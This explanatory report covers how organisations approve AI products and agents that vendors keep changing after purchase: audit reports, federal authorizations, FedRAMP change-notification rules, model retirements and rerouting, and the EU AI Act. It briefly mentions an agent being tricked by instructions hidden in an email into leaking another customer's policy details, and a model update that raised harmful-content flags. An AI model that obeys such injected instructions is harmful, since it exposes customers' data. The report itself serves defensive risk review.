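# Security approval of AI models and agents that change after purchase

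## What a security approval covers and how it is obtained

A security approval is an organisation's recorded decision that its staff may use a named product with stated data and for stated purposes. Companies, hospitals and public agencies make this decision before connecting outside software to their records, because a weakness in a vendor's product can expose the buyer's data. In the US government, the formal approval is called an authorization to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security authorization (to operate)* defines it as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the risk.

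Many products now submitted for approval contain AI. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce output, such as text or code, in response to a request. Buyers seldom hold a copy of the model. A cloud-served model receives requests from the buyer's software over the internet and runs on computers that the vendor controls, so the vendor can replace the model without changing anything the buyer owns. A tool is a function that a model can call, such as one that searches a customer database or sends an email. An agent is a model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools.

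### From request to signature

Suppose an insurance company wants an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their policies and drafts replies. The claims department files a request naming the vendor, the purpose and the systems the agent would connect to, a step known as intake. Someone in security then decides whether the request needs a full review. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) reports how organisations make this decision, based on a survey of 1,465 people who work on vendor reviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. About two thirds cited each of three grounds: the vendor could affect compliance with regulations, it sees the most confidential information, or the business depends on it. The insurer's agent would probably meet all three. Many vendors meet none or are missed, and on average these organisations review 36% of the outside companies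 they deal with.

Some AI never goes through intake. *Inheriting the Receipts* (Rockie Brockway, 2026) describes models that vendors embed in software a company already pays for and switch on by default, under a contract amendment that probably nobody read. In *Enterprises Are Handing Over Authority and Calling It a Software Purchase*, the journalist David Barry cites a survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 14% of agents went live with full approval from security and IT. Gravitee has something to sell, so its figure deserves some caution, but it fits the pattern Brockway describes.

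If the request reaches the security team, the team classifies the data. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, explains that US agencies have long sorted cloud services into three levels. A breach would do limited harm at the low level, serious harm at the moderate level, and severe or catastrophic harm at the high level. About 76% of the authorizations that GAO counted in April 2023 were moderate. Private companies use their own labels, which also determine how much evidence reviewers ask for and what data the approval covers. Approval to run the insurer's agent on routine claims emails, for example, does not cover medical files.

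The vendor then completes a questionnaire about encryption, staff access, subcontractors and incident handling. In the Ponemon survey, 25% of respondents used their own questionnaire, 26% used an industry standard one, and most of the rest used a mixture or a list drawn from regulations. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why security questionnaires are a familiar but ineffective norm for assessing risk* argues that reviewers find the answers hard to verify, and that an answer that was acceptable when the vendor gave it may no longer hold by the time the buyer starts using the product. Questionnaires may also omit AI altogether, since only 18% of Ponemon's respondents included it among the risks they assess.

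### The auditor's report

Because a vendor's own answers are weak evidence, buyers also ask for an audit report, usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Controls are the procedures and technical measures that protect the service, such as limits on who can log in to the live servers or rules about who must approve new code. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but an audit need not cover all five.

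SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type I report covers a single date. For example, the auditor in METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) examined whether that organisation, which tests AI models, had suitably designed controls as of August 1, 2025, but not whether the controls worked after that. A Type II report covers a period, which according to arc42's *SOC 2* lasts at least three months and typically six to twelve. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), the auditor gives an opinion on whether the vendor described its system fairly and whether its controls were suitably designed and operated effectively. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. The accounting firm KPMG adds that the examination highlights deviations, so a buyer should read the exceptions as well as the opinion.

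ContractPodAi, which sells AI software for managing contracts, posted its *Report on ContractPod Technologies Inc.'s Description of Its System* (2025) in June 2025. This Type II report covers security, availability and confidentiality from October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024. If a buyer relied on it that June and signed for a year, then by June 2026 they would be using a product whose controls the auditor had last examined about twenty months earlier, unless they had asked for a newer report in the meantime. Some reports cover a much shorter period, such as the Type II report from QuesTek Innovations (2025), which covers three months from late November 2023 to late February 2024.

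The age of a SOC 2 report matters less than its scope. The auditor's opinion covers the vendor's controls and does not fix which version of the product the buyer gets. To test how a vendor approves changes, an auditor examines a sample of approvals. If the vendor followed its own procedure when it replaced one model with another, the control worked and the auditor has no exception to report. The buyer learns that changes went through a procedure, which is useful, but not whether the agent still behaves as it did in the demonstration.

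### Penetration test, contract and sign-off

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into the product and write up the weaknesses they find. Their report covers the build they tested, in the days they had and within the limits the vendor agreed. Shahram Anver, whose company Cleric sells an agent, told Barry that an agent vendor without a SOC 2 Type II report, a published trust centre (a web page of security documents) and independently verified penetration test results "shouldn't be getting access to production systems". These are minimum requirements, but Ryoji Morii, a consultant whom Barry also interviewed, thinks most buyers stop at certifications and contract terms and pay too little attention to how much authority the agent's connections give it. This is the more pressing worry for the insurer. Testers could find the vendor's servers in good order and never test what the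 agent would do with an email written to trick it into sending out somebody else's policy details.

The lawyers meanwhile negotiate contract terms on data use, liability, service levels and, sometimes, notice of changes. The questionnaire, audit and penetration test describe a past date or period, so the contract is the only document in the file that covers what the vendor does after signing. It binds the vendor until the end of the term, but only to the commitments written in it.

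The reviewers then list what they found, and a manager decides whether to insist on fixes, accept the risk or refuse approval. Buyers often bring vendors on board before the fixes are finished. Only 16% of Ponemon's respondents reported that at least nine tenths of the remediation work was complete before the vendor came on board, and 18% reported that none was. Among those who reported that half or less was complete, 66% blamed a shortage of staff time and 46% an immediate need for the vendor. ProcessUnity points out that a buyer who has already signed has little leverage to demand fixes.

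### The authorization to operate

In the federal process, described in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the owner of a system assembles a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, a plan for fixing known weaknesses, and an executive summary. The package goes to an authorizing official, a senior manager who alone can accept the risk, is answerable for doing so, and cannot delegate the decision. The official weighs the risk against the agency's mission and grants or denies the authorization. A grant comes with terms and conditions and, normally, a termination date.

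An authorizing official who grants an ATO accepts future risk for a particular system in a particular agency, whereas the auditor who writes a SOC 2 report gives an opinion about a vendor's past and takes on none of the buyer's risk.

An agency that buys a cloud service does not usually inspect the vendor's data centre itself. It relies on FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies the security of cloud services so that many agencies can use one assessment. On the route that GAO describes for services with an agency sponsor, the vendor hires an independent assessor, the assessor tests the service and reports, the vendor plans its repairs, and the agency reviews the whole file before it issues an ATO. FedRAMP used to call its own result an "authorization" too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that FedRAMP switched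 to "certification" to prevent confusion with the ATO. (The same rules replaced the three impact levels with four certification classes.)

A FedRAMP certification gives agencies shared evidence, but each agency still decides whether to approve a particular use with particular data. FedRAMP (2026) requires every agency to complete its own ATO for a system that uses a certified service. It also forbids agencies to demand more security material from the vendor unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

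Federal renewal requirements have loosened. Agencies had to reauthorize their systems every three years until the White House revised its information policy in 2016, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130*. NIST now lets an official drop the authorization's termination date if the agency's monitoring is "sufficiently robust and mature" to keep the official informed. FedRAMP's older process, preserved for reference in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, combined annual assessments with advance approval of significant changes. Private buyers vary widely in how often they receive updates on their vendors' security. In the Ponemon survey, 9% received them nightly, 27% yearly and 18% never.

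### How long a review takes

There are few good figures on how long a review takes. The most detailed come from the Ponemon survey, in which respondents estimated the average time from the launch of one vendor review to its close. 21% said under 30 days, 19% one to three months, 23% four to six months, 24% seven to twelve months, and 13% more than a year, so 60% said four months or longer. Vendors cause much of the delay. On average, 27% of them never return the questionnaire.

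These numbers support little more than the conclusion that reviews often take months. ProcessUnity, which sponsored the research, sells software that speeds up such reviews. Ponemon got usable answers from about 3% of the 45,675 people in its sampling frame, and those answers were estimates rather than logged times. Some answers also seem inconsistent. A fifth of respondents put the typical wait for a questionnaire at more than a year, yet only 13% said the whole review took that long. A different survey, reported by Security Magazine, found that 44% of organisations take three weeks or more to bring a new vendor on board, which suggests that many others are faster. Bringing a vendor on board is not the same as finishing its review, as the figures on postponed fixes show, but the gap between the two surveys is still wide.

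Official figures are firmer, but they cover different parts of the process. According to FedRAMP (2025), final authorization took over a year, and sometimes nearly two, at the start of fiscal year 2025. By September 2025, the programme had cut its final review to under 30 days. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, put the new time at about five weeks (GSA, 2025). These improvements seem to be mainly in the last stage. Previously, a vendor new to the programme could expect the entire process to take two to three years if it found an agency to sponsor it.

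Only scattered reports exist on how long the ATO itself takes. *Taking the ATO process from 6 months to 30 days* (2018), by the government software team 18F, reports that the team's division cut the time from more than six months for every system to less than one month. The planned stages in an undated National Cancer Institute schedule add up to 24 weeks. None of these figures separates AI products from other software.

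### The assumption behind the signature

All the evidence in the insurer's file describes the agent at some date before the signature, but the approval governs what employees do with it afterwards, perhaps for a year. Relying on that evidence means assuming that the product the vendor described is the one that will run until renewal. This was reasonable for software with a few numbered releases a year, and easy to check, because the security team could see that version 8 had replaced version 7 and ask what was new. A vendor that changes its model every few weeks will have changed it several times before a four-month review ends. Brockway argues that AI needs no new kind of security and that the familiar controls still provide most of the protection, yet holds that quarterly reviews and annual policy updates can no longer keep up.

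The federal process assumes somewhat less stability. NIST expects agencies to keep the authorization package under version control and update it, and FedRAMP advises them to read each of the vendor's ongoing reports for changes that affect the risk they accepted. An authorizing official therefore needs to believe only that somebody will notice the changes that matter and report them, not that the system will stay the same. With AI products, that person may be two companies away, because the insurer's vendor may well rent its model from another firm. Ponemon found that 58% of its respondents do not assess their vendors' subcontractors at all.

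Once the insurer has signed, the value of its approval depends on whether the product has changed, whether the change matters, and what limits the harm if nobody notices.

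## What changes in an AI product after approval

The insurer approved its agent under one name, but several companies supply the agent's parts and can change them on different days. An incoming email passes through most of these parts. The vendor's application adds a system prompt (standing instructions, such as a ban on revealing one customer's policy to another), any memory stored from earlier conversations, and a list of the tools the agent may call. Safety filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers, may block the email. If the product has more than one model, a router picks which one answers.

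The model is a set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Serving software runs the model on the host's computers, often with the weights rounded to a lower numerical precision to reduce the cost. If the model outputs a request to look up a policy, the lookup succeeds only if the agent's account has permission to read that record.

A model's version number normally identifies only the weights. The table covers the weights and other layers of the product, plus the AI features that vendors add to software the buyer already uses.

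| Layer | Who controls it | Does a version number change? | Security property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Model vendor | Yes for a dated version, no for an alias | Resistance to malicious instructions, choice of actions |
| Serving software and precision | Whoever hosts the model | Rarely | Reliability of the tested behaviour |
| System prompt | Product vendor | Rarely | Rules on what the agent may disclose or do |
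| Safety filters | Model vendor or host | Rarely | Which harmful requests get through |
| Routing | Model or product vendor | No | Which model handles the data |
| Memory | Product vendor, within the buyer's settings | No | How long personal data stays and where it resurfaces |
| Connected tools | Each tool's supplier | Sometimes | Where data can go, what the agent can alter |
| Permissions | Buyer's administrators, sometimes the product vendor | No | The most damage one bad action can do |
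| Features on by default | Software vendor | Sometimes, for the software as a whole | Whether approved data reaches a model at all |

### Changes behind the same model name

Some changes to serving software probably matter little to a security team. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), on February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, without changing its weights, for customers who call it through the API, the interface that connects their software to the model. A fix on September 25, three days after GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out, had larger consequences. It corrected an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood pictures, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Both models kept their names. If the insurer had just finished testing one of them on photographs of damaged cars, it would have had to test again.

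Customers heard about both changes because OpenAI published them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists changes a host might make without announcing them, such as rounding the weights further to save money or switching to a lighter model at busy times. It also reports likely changes at several commercial hosts, though its method cannot identify the causes.

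Vendors sometimes change a product's behaviour by accident. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time in ChatGPT on the Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It unintentionally reduced the Extended setting too, and restored it on February 4. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended, the setting meant for hard questions, got less reasoning than before under the same label. The explanation in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) is dated February 4, the day of the fix.

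A case from June 2025 is more closely related to security. OpenAI released a new snapshot (a fixed copy of the weights) of its o4-mini model to improve the length of its answers. It withdrew the snapshot in less than a week because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags, which are warnings that text may break the rules on harmful content. The change was aimed at length but seems to have also affected safety. OpenAI could see the increase in flags across all its traffic, but a single buyer might not have noticed anything.

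The system prompt is easier to alter than the weights because it is only text. In three incidents in 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues summarise the explanations as rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. One person with access to the prompt can change how the product behaves for all its users at once, without training anything. A SOC 2 auditor who samples the changes a vendor approved could easily miss an edit an employee made without approval.

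Filters and routing can cause a different model to answer under the approved name. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it added safeguards under which Claude Opus 4.8 answers queries on some topics instead, so a buyer who approves Fable 5 also needs to test Opus 4.8. According to a news digest, AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, Anthropic later suspended Fable 5 over US export controls and brought it back under the same name with stricter filters. The digest also mentions a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June and warns that ordinary debugging work can trigger the fallback. This evidence is second-hand, but Anthropic described the same fallback mechanism at launch. Stricter filters may well block more attacks, but they also send more of the buyer's work to a model the buyer may never have tested.

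### Memory, tools, permissions and default features

Changes to memory and storage affect confidentiality even if the model gives the same answers. On August 25, 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to work across ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list memory as on by default for individual plans and off by default for business plans. On May 29 of the same year, OpenAI changed how long its API keeps temporary copies of repeated text, which it stores so that later requests cost less. The default became 24 hours for every organisation without a zero-data-retention arrangement. If the insurer's reviewers had written a shorter period into the approval, somebody would have had to notice the change and check the setting.

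An agent's tools can change after approval, as they did in Google's Antigravity agent, which writes code and manages files. On September 17, 2026, Google (2026) replaced the May version and gave customers until October 5 to switch. The old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it with a tool called write_file. The new agent had one tool for creating files, another for replacing chosen lines, and two for searching. Google changed the version name and published a comparison of the tools, which is about as much openness as a buyer can hope for. But a security team that logged file changes by watching for write_file would have recorded nothing from the new agent until the team rewrote its rule. Eight weeks later, Google also made a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the agent's default, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Google's notices. Tools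 from outside suppliers can change without any action by the model vendor.

The buyer has most control over permissions, because its own administrators decide which records the agent's account can open. The vendor may still decide who approves individual requests. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI let developers who build agents on its service have a model approve or deny certain tool and permission requests. The option is off by default, but the insurer's vendor, as the developer, could turn it on even if the insurer had signed the contract expecting a person to confirm each sensitive request. OpenAI also began letting developers replace an agent's whole list of tools during a session.

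New AI features in approved software are harder to catch because they skip the intake review. NHI Mgmt Group's *Why do point-in-time reviews fail for shadow AI?* (2026) gives the examples of a collaboration suite that gains AI summaries and a customer database that gains an assistant. The purchase record stays the same while the vendor starts sending documents to a model, perhaps in another country. The article gives no figures on how often this happens. Software that already has AI changes in similar ways. According to 9to5Mac, Apple switched ChatGPT requests made through Siri and Apple's writing tools from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with iOS 26. According to Claude Marketplaces (2026), Anthropic changed the default model in Claude Code, its programming tool, on June 30, 2026, and a day later made the tool's helper agents run in the background by default.

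Vendors sometimes leave new models and features off by default for business customers. 9to5Mac notes that OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off for enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. Anthropic did the same with its memory feature. The large AI companies seem to take more care with business accounts than with personal ones, but this does little to protect a company whose staff use personal accounts at work.

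### Aliases and dated versions

Buyers can control when the weights change, at least for a while, by choosing a model name that is not an alias. An alias is a name that the vendor may point at a newer model at any time. For example, OpenAI's chat-latest points to a recent model from ChatGPT, so a buyer who approves it is also approving future models. OpenAI introduced chat-latest in May 2026, had changed the model behind it four times by October 7, and recommends other models for live products.

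Some aliases have names that don't show they are aliases. For example, gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol, and Google Cloud has listed gemini-2.0-flash as an automatically updated alias for the stable version gemini-2.0-flash-001. A reviewer has to check the vendor's documentation to find out whether such a name is an alias.

A dated version, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is a name that the vendor says will always refer to the same model. It lets the buyer test new weights before switching to them. It doesn't let the buyer do this for the other layers in the table, and it lasts only until the vendor retires the model.

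### How vendors retire models

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14, 2026 that they would shut down on January 14, 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, with notice on November 23, 2026 and retirement on January 22, 2027. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, gives 14 days, although it may adjust this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

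The amount of notice Google gave for model changes varied widely in autumn 2026. Google announced the end of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its release notes on October 8, the day it took effect. It gave 29 days' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, according to notices reproduced by Releasebot.

These dates apply only where the named company runs the service. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. Anthropic emails customers who have an active deployment on its own API, so the notice goes to the insurer's vendor, or to the reseller that supplies the vendor, rather than to the insurer. Hosts can also revise their dates, as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record for several Gemini models on September 14.

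After a model is retired, requests to it may fail or reach a different model. At Anthropic, they fail. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the workflow automation company Make, warned that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working after that date. This is a nuisance, and could be a serious one for a hospital or an insurer, but no data reaches an unapproved model.

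Google also used to turn off its stable models completely when it shut them down, according to its *Gemini deprecations* as of December 2025. Gemini 3.8 Flash has answered requests addressed to Gemini 3.7 Flash since October 8, 2026, and those addressed to Gemini 2.5 Pro since December 1. Microsoft similarly began upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o on its cloud automatically on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before retirement, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

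Rerouting keeps the customer's product running, but the insurer's settings can still show the model it approved while its customers' emails go to another one. Google published each of these changes, so a buyer can learn about them from the notices but not from its own configuration. For a security approval, an error is safer than rerouting because somebody has to make a decision before the agent runs again.

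### The pace of releases in autumn 2026

The table uses the vendors' own dates to show how often new versions appear. It leaves out models built only for speech, images or specialised research. It covers OpenAI up to November 5 and the other two vendors up to November 18.

| Vendor | General-purpose models released | Average gap between release dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (September 3), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 22), GPT-6.1 Sol (September 29), GPT-6.1 Terra (October 26) | 18 days |
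| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1), Opus 5.5 (September 22), Sonnet 5.5 (September 28), Haiku 5.5 (October 7), Fable 5.2 (November 9) | 17 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2), Gemini 4 Argon (October 13), Carbon (November 10), Hydrogen (November 12), Neon (November 18) | 19 days |

Most of the dates for Anthropic are inferences. Anthropic lists the earliest date it might retire each model, which appears to be exactly one year after launch, as it is for Fable 5.1.

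The averages overstate the pace for a buyer who follows a single product line. A buyer who needs Anthropic's Fable models had about ten weeks between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and could ignore a new Haiku. The gaps were much shorter in other lines. Google released Gemini Flash 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 within six weeks between July and September, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol.

### How far a review falls behind

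Suppose a vendor releases a new version every 14 days, a little faster than the averages above, and a buyer starts a 60-day review on the day a version comes out. Newer versions appear on days 14, 28, 42 and 56, so the reviewed version is four behind when it passes on day 60. The number of newer versions is the review time divided by the gap between releases, rounded down. Here, 60/14 = 4.3, which rounds down to four.

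If the team then reviews the latest version, from day 56, it finishes on day 120. Staff use the first version until then, by which time eight newer ones exist. To review every release, a team would have to start about 26 reviews a year and would have an average of 4.3 under way at any time. With a four-month review, which is not unusual in the Ponemon survey, that average doubles to about 8.6. With a 60-day review and releases at the pace of the Fable models, the average falls below one, and the team can keep up.

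Being four versions behind is not harmful in itself. An older model that the buyer has tested may work well for routine claims emails, and the team can skip the versions in between. Problems arise when the vendor withdraws a version before the buyer has had much use from it. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, and Google began rerouting its requests 56 days later, so a 60-day review that started at launch would have approved a model that was no longer in service. Gemini 4 Argon came out on October 13, and Google will replace it with Gemini 4 Carbon on December 15. A 60-day review of Argon would finish on December 12, leaving the buyer three days to use it. Google considers the two models compatible enough that existing software will keep working, but Carbon can spend longer reasoning on hard tasks, and Google advises customers to check their limits on output and waiting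 time.

Notice periods raise the same problem when a model is retired. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is just long enough for a 60-day review of the replacement if the review starts on the day of the notice. A buyer whose review takes four months would have to start two months before the notice arrived or go without the agent for two months. Either review would fit within OpenAI's six-month notice period but not within DigitalOcean's 14-day one.

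Staff may skip approval if it takes too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a report by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, based on interviews with 154 executives. Several of their organisations still put work that takes days through reviews meant for six-month IT programmes, and some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. AWS sells AI services and has an interest in quicker approvals, but the report is consistent with Gravitee's finding that most agents go live without full approval.

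## Which changes reopen an approval

A buyer that can't review every release has to decide which changes need a new review. Private companies write their own rules for this, if they have any. US federal agencies have common rules for the cloud services they share, and FedRAMP rewrote those rules in 2026. Vendors used to ask permission for significant changes, but under the new rules they notify their customers instead, often after the change is live.

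### The old process and its replacement

FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a significant change, which is one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Under the old process, a vendor planning such a change met the agency's authorizing official and presented an analysis of its effects on security. If they agreed that the change was more than routine, the vendor wrote a formal request and an independent assessor wrote a test plan. The official had to approve both before the vendor could make the change. The assessor then tested the result, and the official decided whether to accept it. If the official rejected it, the vendor had to fix the problems or restore the previous version.

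The official therefore ruled twice on each change. That may have worked for replacing a database, but a vendor that releases a model every two or three weeks would probably have had several requests open at once.

In 2024, the White House budget office (OMB) published *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, which encourages FedRAMP to monitor how a vendor manages its changes instead of examining each one, and to let vendors deploy changes at their own pace without advance approval. FedRAMP published draft rules in April 2025. In February 2026 it made notification an option for vendors in general and aimed for most vendors on its older certification route to adopt it by the end of the year, according to FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026). The final rules, published on June 24, 2026 in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), make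 notification compulsory.

A vendor's compliance date depends on its route to certification. Rev5 is the older route, named after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls, and 20x is a newer one that relies more on automated evidence. Vendors seeking their first 20x certification have had to follow the new rules since July 4, 2026, and those seeking their first Rev5 certification must follow them from January 1, 2027. Vendors that are already certified must also comply from January 1, but they have a grace period until June 1, 2027 for Rev5 and until the next independent assessment for 20x. In the meantime, one of an agency's vendors may still ask permission while another only sends notices.

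### How a vendor classifies a change

The vendor answers a fixed series of questions, starting with whether the change is significant. If it is, the vendor then asks whether it would move the service to a different certification class, the rating that replaced the old impact levels. A class change is the only category of change that always requires a new assessment.

If the class stays the same, the vendor asks whether the change is routine recurring. This category covers work that staff do regularly, such as adding capacity, updating firewall rules, installing patches and deploying code with "normal fixes and improvements". Vendors should not send formal notices about these changes.

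The next question is whether the change is transformative. FedRAMP calls a change transformative if it alters the service's risk profile, needs its own project plan and budget, or forces extensive updates to the security documents. One example is moving a large amount of customer data to another data centre. FedRAMP expects such changes to be rare and thinks a small service may go years without one. Any significant change that fits none of these descriptions is adaptive.

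A vendor must notify its customers of an adaptive change within 10 business days after finishing it, and must describe any new risks it found. A transformative change requires four notices:

- initial plans, at least 30 business days before the vendor starts
- final plans, at least 10 business days before it starts
- a notice within 5 business days after it finishes
- another within 5 business days after it has verified the result, with the assessor's report if there is one

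In an emergency, the vendor can make even a transformative change first and send the paperwork later. Each notice must explain why the vendor chose the change's category, how the change affects customers and who approved it.

FedRAMP gives two examples that involve AI. Adding models to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability is transformative if it affects customer data differently from existing capabilities, for instance because the vendor connects a new third-party service or trains on the data. Neither example appeared in the May 2025 draft guidance.

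### Four changes to one agent

FedRAMP's rules don't bind the insurer, but a federal benefits agency could buy the same kind of agent to answer claimants' emails. The table classifies four changes the agent's vendor might make. Only the classification of a new model under the same service follows directly from one of FedRAMP's examples, and the others are inferences from FedRAMP's tests.

| Change | Likely category | When the vendor must give notice | What would alter the category |
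|---|---|---|---|
| Minor update to the current model | Routine recurring | No formal notice | Adaptive if the update breaks existing functions or needs careful planning |
| New model under the same service | Adaptive | Up to 10 business days after finishing | Transformative if customer data reaches a new service |
| New tool that sends email | Transformative | 30 business days before starting | Perhaps adaptive if the service already emails the same data to the same people |
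| Move to another vendor's model | Transformative | 30 business days before starting | Adaptive if the new model runs on a host the service already uses |

Minor updates are the most awkward case. A change can only be routine if it happens regularly, so a vendor that adjusts its model every two weeks has a better argument for sending no notice than one that does so once a year. This makes sense for firewall rules, because frequent practice makes mistakes less likely. It is less convincing for model weights, because each round of training can change the model's behaviour in ways the last round did not.

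Adding the email tool seems to be a transformative change because it gives customer data a new way to leave the agency. But if the agency's own administrator connects the tool, the vendor has changed nothing and doesn't have to give notice. The agency then has to check the change against its own ATO.

A move to another vendor's model could count as either transformative or adaptive. If the agent's maker starts sending email data to a new company, the change is clearly transformative. But some cloud hosts offer models from several companies, and a maker that switches models within the same host can argue that no data has reached a new service and that the change is adaptive. The agent's behaviour might change just as much in both cases.

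A maker may also be unable to give the required notice of a transformative change. The notice period is thirty business days, or six weeks, while DigitalOcean gives two weeks' notice before retiring a model. A maker that relied on such a host and had to switch suppliers could not give six weeks' notice unless it had started planning before the host announced the retirement. FedRAMP's emergency exception might cover the switch, although a scheduled retirement is hard to call an emergency.

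### Changes in behaviour that leave the data flow alone

Both of FedRAMP's AI examples depend on where customer data goes and what happens to it there. This criterion works well for AI features added to software an agency already uses. For example, a vendor that adds AI summaries to a document service by sending the documents to an outside model has to announce its plans six weeks ahead.

It works less well for changes in behaviour. The o4-mini snapshot that OpenAI withdrew after a rise in content flags sent no data anywhere new. Neither did the altered system prompts at xAI, or OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time. If a FedRAMP-certified service had made the same cut, its vendor could have called it routine, because FedRAMP's examples of routine work include "changing or tuning performance configurations". The snapshot would probably have counted as adaptive at most.

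FedRAMP's general criteria are broader than its examples. A change that alters the service's risk profile is transformative even if the data stays where it was, so a vendor that knew a new model was easier to trick should treat the switch as transformative. The vendor would have to test the model's behaviour before choosing a category to find this out, but for an adaptive change FedRAMP requires it to verify existing functions and secure configuration only after the change. A vendor that skips the earlier test may choose the wrong category in good faith.

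This is a bigger problem for agents than for most software. The insurer's agent already reads policy files and writes to customers. A new model that is more likely to obey instructions hidden in an incoming email can leak another customer's details through connections the insurer has approved, without any new data flow. Rules about data flow limit how much the agent can leak, but how often it leaks depends on the model's behaviour.

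A buyer that writes its own rules should therefore start a full review when its data has a new destination or use, and run a shorter set of behaviour tests when the weights, system prompt, filters or tools change. The buyer could automatically narrow the agent's permissions until the agent passes those tests.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a test that could cover changes in behaviour. It applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before they go on the market. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then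 counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under general EU product guidance, the provider can skip tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

The Act's requirements cover accuracy and robustness, so a new model that makes a hiring tool less accurate can count as a substantial modification even if the data still goes to the same place. The official explanation in *Recital 128* is broader. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system, and read literally it could include almost every new model. Schnurr argues against reading it this broadly because providers might stop improving their systems to avoid repeated assessments. He would exempt routine updates, and suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. FedRAMP's rules classify each change separately and have no such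 check.

Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on whether the provider anticipated such updates in the original assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a description of planned changes needs. It isn't yet clear, for example, whether a provider could simply write that it will update the underlying model from time to time.

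Even a planned update to one AI system can create risks in another that depends on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second to warn ward staff when a patient gets worse. The ward system sets its alarm threshold according to the risk score. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system's maker tested the alarms with the old scores, so they may become less reliable. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification on its own, yet the risk to patients has changed. An agent that takes its input from other AI tools could have the same problem.

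Buyers can also trigger the rule. Suppose a retailer reconfigures its hiring tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this would probably be a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would take on the provider's legal duties for the modified system.

Most office assistants and agents fall outside the rule because the Act does not list their intended purposes as high-risk. They never go through a conformity assessment, so a regulator has no baseline to compare a new version with. Schnurr also doubts that the Act's rules on changes of purpose suit agents, since an agent with access to a company's systems might end up doing high-risk work without anyone deciding to use it for that.

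The high-risk duties don't yet apply. A regulation extending the deadlines took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives these dates. The EU's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

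### Change control plans for medical devices

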